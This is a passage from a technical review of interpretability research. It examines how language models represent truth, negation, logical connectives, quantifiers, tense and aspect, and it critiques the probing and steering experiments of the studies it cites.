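where each name stands for the average activation of that kind of sentence. The result is base-true sentences minus base-false ones.

*Truth is Universal* reports the two truth directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier based on them distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

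Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked for all three directions in layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They took the four versions of each sentence about a city and searched for directions along which the versions differed most. The first direction separated the sentences by truth, the second by base truth and the third by polarity.

They describe the three directions as orthogonal (perpendicular), but their method can only return perpendicular directions. Finding three is also unsurprising, because four kinds of sentence give four average activations, and the formula above has four vectors, so it can always reproduce them exactly. The substantive finding is that the truth direction isn't zero and works for cities that weren't used to find it. If the model had stored only b and q, no linear probe could have recovered t, as the earlier proof about b × q shows.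 By layer 16, the model has therefore computed this product, at least for simple sentences about cities.

### When a probe carries over to "not"

The formula also predicts when a probe trained on affirmative sentences will work on negated ones. The average difference between true and false sentences is $2(v_t + v_b)$ for affirmative sentences and $2(v_t - v_b)$ for negated ones. The dot product of these two differences is

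$$4\left(\lVert v_t\rVert^2-\lVert v_b\rVert^2\right)$$

If the base-truth vector is longer than the truth vector, the dot product of the differences is negative, and a difference-in-means probe scores false negated sentences above true ones. If the two vectors are equally long, the differences are perpendicular and the probe performs at chance on negated sentences. If the truth vector is longer, the probe generalizes to negated sentences.

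Marks and Tegmark saw this whole sequence in one model, LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. For the Qwen model, Vicidomini reports a cosine of −0.415 between the two directions, so the base-truth vector was still the longer one at the layer tested.

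*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) has the most detailed layer-by-layer results. Poulis et al. trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activation at the full stop of sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both.

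Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between true and false sentences each direction explains. At layer 7, base truth explained about 38% and truth about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, both explained about 33%. By layer 16, truth explained more than base truth, whose share was falling. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, which seems right.

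### Surface features or unfinished reasoning?

Their explanation of the early layers is less convincing. They call the base-truth direction the "polarity direction" and conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, a surface feature. But every sentence in the training data was affirmative, so polarity couldn't have helped the probe separate true sentences from false ones. Polarity also can't separate "Paris is not in France" from "Paris is not in Spain", since both are negated. An AUROC near 0 on negated sentences requires factual information, such as where Paris is.

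A better reading is that the model first computes whether Paris is in the country named and then applies "not". This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that attention heads around layer 14 in the base version of the same model were important for combining "not" with the concept it negates. Layer 14 is between layer 12, where the two directions were equal, and layer 16, where the truth direction was ahead.

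Still, the early direction might represent something simpler than base truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association", since Paris and France are associated whether or not a sentence contains "not". The direction might also represent the probability of the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's log-probability correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities but at −0.63 for negated ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country.

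A probe would show the same reversal on negated sentences whether it detected base truth, association or probability. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could help to separate these explanations, because it is false but the two names are closely associated. If early probes scored it as true, they would be detecting association.

Another useful test would be to push an early activation along the base-truth direction while the model processes a negated sentence. If the model applies "not" later, shifting "Paris is in Spain" towards true should make it label "Paris is not in Spain" as false. Poulis and colleagues recorded activations but did not change them.

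This kind of reversal also occurs without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". A direction for whether x is larger than y would produce that pattern. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction.

### Does it take a more capable model?

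In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

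Bao and colleagues set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, and tested only one layer of each model. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B, this was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found truth and base truth evenly balanced at that layer in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Schouten and Bloem found a clear truth direction in Llama-2-7B at layer 16.

The failures may therefore mean only that the smaller models hadn't yet applied the negation at the layer tested. A truth direction may still have existed there, because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can miss one. Capability may still matter, but a fair test would have to probe every layer and train on both affirmative and negated sentences.

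The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the truth directions in the two settings were almost perpendicular. Differently worded requests to judge a statement gave similar directions.

### Are "true" and "false" opposites?

If a model negates a statement by multiplying its representation by −1, true and false statements should lie in opposite directions along a single axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that they don't. They used true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false. They trained one probe to separate true statements from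 all the others, and a second to separate false statements from all the others.

Two exactly opposite directions have an effective rank of 1, and two perpendicular ones have an effective rank of 2. Across 16 models, the average effective rank was 1.73 for a standard linear probe and 1.93 for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, which uses every token in the sentence. They conclude that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

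The invented statements could produce this result by themselves. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for invented ones, and a second is 1 for statements about real things and 0 for invented ones. The best "is true" probe then points along (1, 1), because it has to exclude both false and invented statements, and the best "is false" probe points along (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, even though true and false statements have opposite values on the first coordinate. The study gives good reason to add a direction for whether the model has any information about the subject, but it doesn't rule out a single axis for truth.

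Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models by shifting the activation along these directions just before the answer (after "The city of Riga is in", for example). This affected the correct continuation more than a random one, by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations depending on how they had found the direction. Truth directions therefore influence what the models write, at least modestly.

### What "and" and "or" require

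"And" and "or" are easier than negation in one respect, because a model could compute them by adding the truth values of two statements. Suppose each statement is coded as +1 if true and −1 if false. The sum minus 1 is positive only when "A and B" is true, and the sum plus 1 is positive only when "A or B" is true.

| A | B | Sum | "A and B": sum − 1 | "A or B": sum + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | +2 | +1 | +3 |
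| true | false | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| false | true | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| false | false | −2 | −3 | −1 |

In this scheme, replacing "or" with "and" shifts the score by −2 for every pair of statements. The scores aren't exactly +1 and −1, and getting those values would require multiplication, as in Mizraji's vector logic. But a later layer that uses only the sign of the score could work without it. Shifts could therefore represent "and" and "or", but they cannot represent "not".

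The same table shows why detecting the truth of a conjunction is weak evidence that a model represents "and". AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks sentences. The plain sum ranks every true conjunction (+2) above every false one (0 or −2), and every true disjunction (+2 or 0) above every false one (−2). A probe that used only the sum would therefore have a perfect AUROC on both, although the sum ignores the connective. "And" and "or" give different truth values only when one statement is true and the other false. A proper test would join the same mixed pair with each connective and check that the scores fall on opposite sides of a fixed threshold.

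### How truth probes carry over

Bao and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. The probes did better on "and" than on "or" for three of the six topics (animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words). If the model represented a compound statement as a plain sum of its parts, the probes would have done equally well on both connectives, so the representation must be more complicated or noisier.

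Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer from simple facts to sentences that join two of them with "and", such as the claim that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. Marks and Tegmark observed that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than true and false simple statements do. The model may need extra layers to combine the two halves, but the greater length of conjunctions could also explain the difference.

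Long and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on 14 other sets of statements, most of them conjunctions and disjunctions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on these sets peaked at layer 16, compared with about layer 14 for simple statements. The researchers took activations from the last token before the model answered "True" or "False", so the probes may partly have detected the answer it was about to give.

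They also report how often the models themselves judged each type of statement correctly. The table gives the results for a neutral prompt.

| Model | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 94% | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 91% | 78% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 91% | 89% | 82% |
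| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 94% | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 90% | 90% | 55% |

These models judge simple negated statements almost as well as affirmative ones, though they do poorly on the open questions in the previous section. Most of them find "or" much harder. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on a balanced set, and a model that treated "or" like "and" might too. Separate scores for pairs with one true and one false statement would help distinguish these two explanations.

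Some of the difficulty may come from ordinary usage. People who know that Paris is in France rarely say "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain", so a model may treat the sentence as unusual. Whatever the reason, researchers can't expect to find a direction that performs "or" in a model that gets 53% of disjunctions right.

None of these studies isolated a direction for a connective. One could take pairs of sentences that differ only in "and" or "or", compute the difference-in-means vector from "or" to "and", and add it to the model's activations on new sentences with "or". If this has the same effect as replacing "or" with "and", the model's judgement should change from true to false when exactly one of the two joined clauses is true, and stay the same otherwise.

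### Tracing a logical formula

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) intervened in models while the models solved short logic problems. A typical prompt gives two facts (A is true, B is false), defines C in symbols as "not A or not B" and asks for the value of C. The problems cover 11 logical rules, and some need an intermediate step. They analysed Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen3 models, using only prompts that a model solved both before and after one of the facts was changed.

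Replacing the activations of each part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time, showed in which layers that part mattered. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. The order was the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

They then used activation patching, copying activations from the original prompt into one whose answer differed because B was true. In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the words "True" and "False". The largest effect was at the last token of the formula in the middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Patching the operator tokens had almost no effect.

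The two prompts contained the same operators and differed only in a fact, so patching could show only how information about that fact moved through the model. The result therefore doesn't show that the operators are unimportant. Finding out how the model represents "or" would require pairs of prompts in which "or" is replaced with "and". The last token of the formula would be a good place to look.

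The experiments also don't explain the central step, how the model applies the rule. Chen and colleagues identified attention heads that fetch the facts and move them to where the model uses them, but they don't know what the MLP blocks compute, and the model could be applying the rule there. For harder problems, the tokens "True" and "False" kept more of their influence into the late layers, which suggests that the model looks the facts up again rather than relying on an intermediate result it has already computed.

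### "If" and quantifiers

Chen and colleagues know of only one earlier study of this kind, by Hong and colleagues (2024), on "if". Hong and colleagues examined chains of implications in Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models and found four types of attention head, which locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and choose the answer. This is evidence of a procedure spread over several components, but the study didn't test whether the models represent "if" as a linear direction.

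In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. With truth values of +1 and −1, the sign of B − A + 1 is correct in all four cases, so "if" doesn't need multiplication either. But the model has to keep track of which statement is which, because it has to subtract A's truth value from B's, whereas for "and" and "or" it can add the two along one direction. Everyday conditionals are harder still, because people don't always judge them by the formal rule. "If Paris is in Spain, then Rome is in Italy" is true in formal logic, but few people would call it true.

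Some work has studied quantifiers, such as "all", "some" and "exactly two", by probing for the truth of whole sentences. Poulis and colleagues tested statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities had an AUROC of nearly 1. With three cities, the AUROC fell to around 0.8, and longer lists made little further difference. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, which is close to guessing.

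Poulis and colleagues attribute the drop to counting. The logic of the sentences suggests another reason. With two cities, the model only has to check that both are in France, which is a conjunction. With longer lists, it has to compare the number of French cities with the number stated in the sentence. If there is one French city, "exactly 1" is true and "exactly 2" is false, and if there are two, the truth values are reversed. This is the same exclusive-or pattern as b × q. A linear probe can't make this comparison, so it depends on the model having already made it.

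Replacing "some" with "all" makes the true sentence "Some dogs are labradors" false, but leaves "Some labradors are dogs" true. The average change in truth would therefore depend on the choice of sentences, as it does for "not".

### Valid arguments and true conclusions

Syllogisms are arguments built from "all", "some" and "no". Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 of them to study a different property, logical validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats" is valid, although the conclusion is false. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. (How models represent the plausibility of events is a separate matter, for the section on possibility.)

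Models often confuse whether an argument is valid with whether its conclusion is true. When Qwen2.5-32B judged arguments without reasoning step by step, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with false conclusions. It correctly rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 68% of those with true conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed one difference-in-means vector for judgements of validity and another for plausibility. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity vector's similarity to the vectors for two unrelated properties, harmlessness and whether one category includes another, was no higher than 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector reversed many judgements of validity, and the validity vector had the same effect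 on judgements of plausibility.

Across models and prompts, the bias was stronger when the vectors were more alike. But similarity can't fully explain the bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer. Yet across all the models, it did not significantly change how similar the vectors were.

The answer words may explain part of the overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues took activations just before the model answered, and steering worked only in late layers, where activations are closely tied to the next word. "Valid" and "true" have related meanings, so a vector that shifts the model's answer from "false" to "true" may also shift it from "invalid" to "valid". Repeating the experiment with neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would separate the model's judgement from its choice of words.

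Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the bias with another vector, the average activation when a model judges validity minus the average when it judges plausibility. Adding 1.5 times this vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B lowered the bias from 0.35 to 0.07 and raised accuracy slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. Plausibility helps the model with some arguments and hurts it with others, so adding the same vector for every argument can't directly cancel its effect. The vector more likely makes later layers rely less on whether the conclusion is true.

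## Tense and aspect

Tense seems more likely than "not" or "all" to be represented as a linear direction. Tense locates an event in the past, present or future, while aspect describes how the event unfolds, such as whether it is complete or ongoing. English combines three tenses with four aspects to give twelve forms.

| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | She painted the door | She paints the door | She will paint the door |
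| Progressive | She was painting the door | She is painting the door | She will be painting the door |
| Perfect | She had painted the door | She has painted the door | She will have painted the door |
| Perfect progressive | She had been painting the door | She has been painting the door | She will have been painting the door |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described tense and the perfect using three points in time, which *An Annotation Scheme for Reichenbach's Verbal Tense Structure* (2012) calls speech time, event time and reference time. Reference time is the viewpoint from which the speaker describes the event. In "By noon she had painted the door", the reference time is noon, after the painting but before the speaker says the sentence. Tense relates reference time to speech time, and the perfect places event time before reference time. A language model could represent these two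 relations separately.

As the example of "open" and "opened" showed, applying a tense vector twice does not have to restore the original tense. The vector only has to make one of a few categories win. Suppose a model gives each tense a score and uses the highest, and the present has 3, the past 1 and the future 0. Adding 4 to the past score selects the past tense. The same addition would work if the future had a slightly higher score than the present, and it would not change the tense if the past already had the highest score. One vector can therefore produce the past tense from any starting tense, and adding it twice still gives the past. In this respect tense resembles the polarity flag for "not", but with tense no later layer has to reverse a truth value.

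### A direction for each category

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, looked for these directions in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 1,543 labelled sentences with one verb each. Of these, 692 came from existing annotated text, and they had GPT-4o write the rest to cover the rarer forms. They used a separate set of 281 sentences for testing.

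To represent a whole sentence, they added up the activations of its tokens and divided by the square root of the number of tokens. They then computed a vector for each category w, such as "past" or "progressive":

$$\tilde h_w=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb E(h_w)}{\lVert \operatorname{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb E(h_w)\rVert},\qquad \bar\ell_w=\big(\tilde h_w\cdot \mathbb E(h_w)\big)\,\tilde h_w$$

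Here $\mathbb E(h_w)$ is the average activation for sentences in the category, and $\operatorname{Cov}(h_w)$ describes how those activations vary. Multiplying by the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within the category. For instance, past-tense sentences differ widely in topic, so topic should count for little. The first formula gives a direction of length one, and the second scales that direction by how far the category's average lies along it. Unlike a difference-in-means vector, this method doesn't need a matched opposite, so it suits a choice among three or four categories.

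Linear probes could identify tense and aspect almost perfectly. The best probes for tense had an F1 score of 1.0 in both Llama and Qwen (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The best score for aspect was 0.98 in both models, and the best score for the full combination of tense and aspect was 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

Klerings and colleagues then subtracted the past vector from the future vector to get a tense dimension, and the perfect vector from the progressive vector to get an aspect dimension. The cosine similarity between these two dimensions was 0.02. The average over all such pairs, at the layers where steering worked best, was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. They conclude that the models represent tense and aspect largely independently.

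A cosine near zero between the tense and aspect directions is weak evidence that the model represents the two independently. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value (1/√4096), so almost any two unrelated vectors would give a similar result. The result rules out a single direction for both properties, but it doesn't show whether changing one leaves the other unchanged.

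### Steering a sentence into the past

Klerings and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple α of a category's direction at one layer, at the last token, before the model generated each new token. They used three tasks. In the first, the model could write any sentence. In the second, the prompt showed two sentences being repeated, and the model had to repeat a third. In the third, the prompt showed sentences changing from one form to another, such as "I have been walking" to "I have walked", and the model had to make the same change.

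In free sentences, steering produced the intended tense in 94% of cases in Llama and 96% in Qwen. It produced the intended aspect in 66% of cases in Llama and 51% in Qwen. All four rates fell when the prompt set a pattern that conflicted with the steering, with tense in Qwen highest at 73% and aspect lowest at 18% in both models.

An unsteered sentence could score in the free task by chance, because it already has one tense and one aspect. If each prompt counts equally for every target, a model without steering would score 33% for tense and 25% for aspect. Steering clearly controls tense in this setting, but 51% for aspect is a smaller gain than it appears. These are also the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, and they were scored with the probes trained on the same model.

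Steering often changed the topic as well as the verb. In response to one prompt, Llama wrote about a sunset without steering, a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present, and a new school policy when steered towards the future. The similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered outputs averaged 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetitions and 0.77 for conversions from one form to another.

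Steering could change a sentence's meaning even when the model only had to repeat it. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the past as it repeated "He has thought about this", it wrote "He had not thought about anything else". This output meets their criteria for success because it is in the past tense and still in the perfect, but steering also introduced a negation.

They also measured selectivity, the share of cases in which the intended property changed while the other stayed the same. It averaged below 50%, which they take as a sign that steering tense often disturbs aspect and vice versa. But failed attempts also lower selectivity, so it can't exceed the success rate. When steering aspect works only 18% of the time, selectivity is at most 18%, even if steering never disturbs tense.

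Some interference would be unsurprising, because tense and aspect are correlated in ordinary text. *Past, Present, Future* (2017), a study of tense markers in a thousand languages, notes that events that speakers view as complete wholes are mostly in the past. A vector for the past could therefore change the aspect by leading a model to write about a finished event, even if the vector were orthogonal to the aspect direction.

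### Strength, position and duration

The best strength α was between 5 and 25 for Llama and between 100 and 250 for Qwen, whose activations have larger norms. In both models it tended to increase with depth, as the activations grew.

The best layers for tense were 11 to 13 (of 32) in Llama but 20 to 24 (of 28) in Qwen. A vector that works this late probably affects the choice of verb form fairly directly, as a shift would, though Qwen still has a few layers left to process it.

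Subtracting the original tense's vector while adding the new one lowered the success rate by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. If the model uses the tense with the highest score, raising one score is enough, and a second change to the activation mainly adds disruption. Removing only the activation's component along the original tense's direction did less harm.

In a small set of examples that Klerings and colleagues studied by hand, the result depended most on where they added the vector. One prompt asked Llama to repeat "It is snowing". Adding the past vector at "It", just before the model wrote the verb, produced "It was snowing". Adding it after the model had written "is" had no effect, and adding it at every step led to a sentence beginning "It was a day". Adding it to the sentence in the prompt worked only if they changed every token of the verb. When the task was to convert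 a sentence to another form, steering the prompt didn't work.

This timing makes sense if the vector affects the prediction of the next word. The model predicts "is" or "was" from its activation at "It", so adding the vector at later tokens is too late to change the verb.

### The past tense in other languages

Brinkmann and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3-8B that respond to past-tense forms in several languages. A direction that only detected "-ed" would miss forms such as German "ging" ("went") and Turkish "aradı" ("called"). For most grammatical concepts, some features influenced the probes in nearly every language that marks the concept.

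The probes relied mostly on these shared features. Removing every feature that mattered in two or more languages lowered the probes' average performance in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. These averages cover all the concepts, including gender and number, so they don't show how much tense depends on shared features.

Brinkmann and colleagues then steered translations between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one feature by hand for each concept and set it to a multiple of the highest value it normally reached. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past, but for some concepts it often failed. The right multiple varied with the concept and the language. Some interventions produced repetitive or meaningless text.

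Steering one concept rarely changed the others, whereas Klerings and colleagues found poor selectivity. The results may differ because the other concepts here were gender and number, which are much less closely related to tense than aspect is. The source sentence also determines most of a translation's content, so the topic is less free to change.

*TenseLoC* (2025) examined eight languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the tense information that transfers between them comes from attention outputs around layer 16. Transfer was strongest within a language family. Steering English tense features improved the model's accuracy at filling in correctly tensed verbs by up to 11%. The representation probably still depends on how a language marks tense, because family should matter less if the model used one representation of past time for every language. The amount of training data in each language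 could also explain the pattern.

### Verb form or event time?

Models share representations of tense between languages, which shows that these representations are more abstract than spelling. They could still encode only a grammatical category, "past-tense verb", and not when the event happened.

The English probes provide even less evidence about time. At the embedding layer, a model has only looked up a fixed vector for each token, so adding those vectors together amounts to listing the words in the sentence. The probes that Klerings and colleagues trained at this layer scored above 90% for tense and aspect. Their plots of Qwen, in which the tenses and aspects form separate clusters, also come from this layer. Words like "will", "had" and "painted" are enough to produce those clusters.

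Simple cues such as word endings and helper verbs generally work well. *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a classifier that doesn't use a language model, and suggests that these cues make references to the past easier to classify than references to the present or future.

To separate form from time, one needs sentences in which they disagree.

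| Sentence | Verb form | Time of the event |
|---|---|---|
| The train left yesterday | past | past |
| The train leaves tomorrow | present | future |
| So yesterday I get to the station and the train leaves without me | present | past |
| The train has left | present perfect | past |
| If the train left tomorrow, we'd miss the wedding | past | future |

Klerings and colleagues' data already includes one of these mismatches. They label "She has painted the door" as present, which matches its grammar, although the painting is over. A probe that tracked event time would group it with "She painted the door" and score much lower. Their probes scored 1.0, so they must have grouped it with "She paints the door", which means they track grammatical tense. *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation* labels the present perfect as past instead. Training one probe on each set of labels would show whether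 a model also represents event time.

Klerings and colleagues mention "Tomorrow I leave for Paris" as a case that blurs the categories, and they leave to future work whether "he was" and "yesterday" share a representation. A first test could train a probe on "The train left" and "The train will leave", then apply it at the verb in "Tomorrow the train leaves" and "Yesterday the train leaves". The verbs are identical, so only a representation of time could separate them. The adverb has to come first because the activation at "leaves" can't depend on later words.

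In some outputs, steering towards the future may have done more than make "will" more likely. One such output was "I'm going to the store to buy some milk", which uses the present progressive. But the words "going to" also commonly mark the future in English, so steering may only have made familiar future wording more likely.

Some other languages make it easier to test for time separately from verb form. *Temporal Information and Event Markup Language* (2021) notes that Polish speakers can say "Tomorrow I work from 9 to 5" with a present-tense verb, but can't use one this way with "yesterday". Its scheme labels such sentences by their meaning. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) explains that Chinese generally marks completion with 了 in any tense and leaves the time to adverbs or context. If a probe could distinguish past from future events at a Chinese verb whose form was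 the same in both, it could not be relying on the verb's ending.

*RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian sentence pairs, changes either the verb or the adverb in sentences like "Tomorrow he will fly to Italy". Replacing "will fly" with "flew" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and so does replacing "tomorrow" with "yesterday", but making both changes keeps it grammatical. Grammaticality therefore depends on the product of the verb's tense and the adverb's time, just as truth depends on b × q.

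### From a year to a verb

The closest evidence for a direction that connects time to tense comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models prompts like "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". In 13 base models, the year at which the past-tense verbs stopped being more likely than the others was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

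A search in OLMo2-7B found a single direction that controls which verb form the model uses. The method runs two prompts with different years, copies the activation's position along one direction from the first run into the second, and checks whether the verb changes to match. The direction appeared at the last token of the year, in layers 4 through 22. The search failed in a model with random weights, and swapping in values from prompts such as "In summary there" did not work.

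This is better evidence than a probe on finished sentences, because the prompt contains no verb and so the direction can't be detecting "was" or "will". But the years ranged from 1000 to 4000 and the test only measured whether the verb changed tense, so a direction that stored nothing except "past year" or "future year" would pass.

The direction also seems to depend on numbers that look like years. Swapping in values from four-digit numbers unrelated to time worked in more than 90% of cases in the early layers. Van Adrichem and colleagues also replaced the year with 29 named events from 2010 to 2028, such as the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. The OLMo 2 models favoured the past for all of them, including events after their training data ended. The models may not have learned the dates, or the phrasing ("During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there") may suggest a past event.

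The correct tense depends on whether an event comes before or after the present. If it is 1988, "In 2005 there" should continue with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues told a version of OLMo2-1B that the current year was various years from 1900 to 2250. It stated the year it was given correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs changed tense at the right year in only 1.7%. The change always fell between 2019 and 2030. The best of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 53.3% right.

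A model can produce a fixed boundary like this without comparing two times. It could learn from its training data that "In 1960 there" usually continues with "was", and counts of such phrases in OLMo 2's training text closely matched that model's predictions. The direction does control the verb, but in most of these models it works more like a stored association between years and tenses than a calculation about time.

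Years can often be read from a model's activations along an ordered axis. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in languages with plenty of training data, models whose activations arranged dates more linearly also did better at temporal reasoning. This is a correlation across models, so it could arise because generally stronger models do better on both measures.

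### Before and after

Testing for event order may avoid the problem of verb forms, because both verbs in "She locked the door after she painted it" are in the same tense. But it introduces another problem, because stories usually mention events in the order they happened, so order of mention can be mistaken for event order.

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that arrange passages by their position in a text. It learns those directions from a document of random words, which contains no events, so they represent the order of mention, not the order of events. The two orders would differ in a story that begins with a funeral and then goes back to a wedding.

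Models are less accurate on stories that tell events out of order. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6-Luna correctly identified which of two events came first in 44% of cases when the text told them in order and 28% when it reversed them. Three other models' accuracy also dropped. None of the drops was significant after statistical controls, but those controls also removed the effect of the order in which the prompt listed the events.

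Testing models on sound removes verbs as a confound, because the recordings contain none. *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that three audio models attach information about when a sound occurred to the sound's name, along a low-dimensional path. Swapping this information between sounds and steering it towards "before" or "after" suggested that the models use it to judge order. The information was too coarse for exact timing, with errors of about four seconds, and steering it didn't consistently change the times the models reported. Recordings present events in the order they happen, so the order in which a model receives events is still confounded with the order in which they occurred.

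### When "was building" doesn't mean "built"

Aspect affects what one can conclude from a sentence, and the effect depends on the verb. If athletes were running, then they ran, but if a carpenter was building a gazebo, the carpenter may never have finished it. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. It arises because building a gazebo has a natural endpoint and running does not.

This interaction is easier to represent than the one between "not" and truth. The conclusion follows unless the verb is progressive and the event has an endpoint. A linear readout can detect when both conditions hold, just as it can compute "and".

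*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 400 examples, with instructions to use strict logic and ignore common sense. Given a sentence like "The carpenter was building a gazebo," six of the models inferred that the carpenter built the gazebo in at least 94% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 53%. When the text added that a storm had destroyed the frame before the roof was on, the models still made this inference in 46% to 75% of cases.

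Ma and Miyao argue that the models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" but don't use it. Their evidence that models represent it comes from BERT, an older model that was not among the seven they tested. Klerings and colleagues' probes are better evidence, because they detected aspect with a score of 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models Ma and Miyao tested. Llama still treated "was building" as "built" 98% of the time.

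Different prompts changed Llama's answers, but mostly for both kinds of verb at once. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Prompt | "Was running", so "ran" (correct answer: true) | "Was building", so "built" (correct answer: unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict logic | 98% | 2% |
| With the linguistic rule | 99% | 36% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65% | 67% |
| After imagining three interruptions | 0% | 97% |

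Explaining the rule helped a little and did no harm. Prompting Llama to imagine interruptions made it reject nearly every conclusion from a progressive verb, including the valid ones about running. Larger models did better without such prompts, and Qwen2.5-32B answered 91% of the gazebo-type examples correctly.

A steering vector that made every progressive event seem unfinished would probably fail in the same way as the last prompt. For the vector to improve the gazebo case without affecting the runners case, later layers would have to combine it with information about whether the event has an endpoint.

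## Possibility, necessity and expressed uncertainty

"The carpenter was building a gazebo" leaves open whether anyone will ever sit in it. English also has words that leave things open explicitly, such as "might" and "possibly", and words that close them off, such as "must". Linguists call this area of meaning modality. Research on language models uses the term, or something close to it, for three different things:

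- Event possibility is whether something could happen. "Someone chilled a drink using fire" describes an impossible event without using a modal word.
- A modal operator changes a claim. "The door might be open" is a weaker claim than "The door is open".
- Expressed uncertainty is how sure a speaker sounds. "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" give the same answer with different confidence.

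The sentence "You definitely can't chill a drink using fire" sounds certain, contains a modal operator and is about an impossible event, which are three separate properties.

### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

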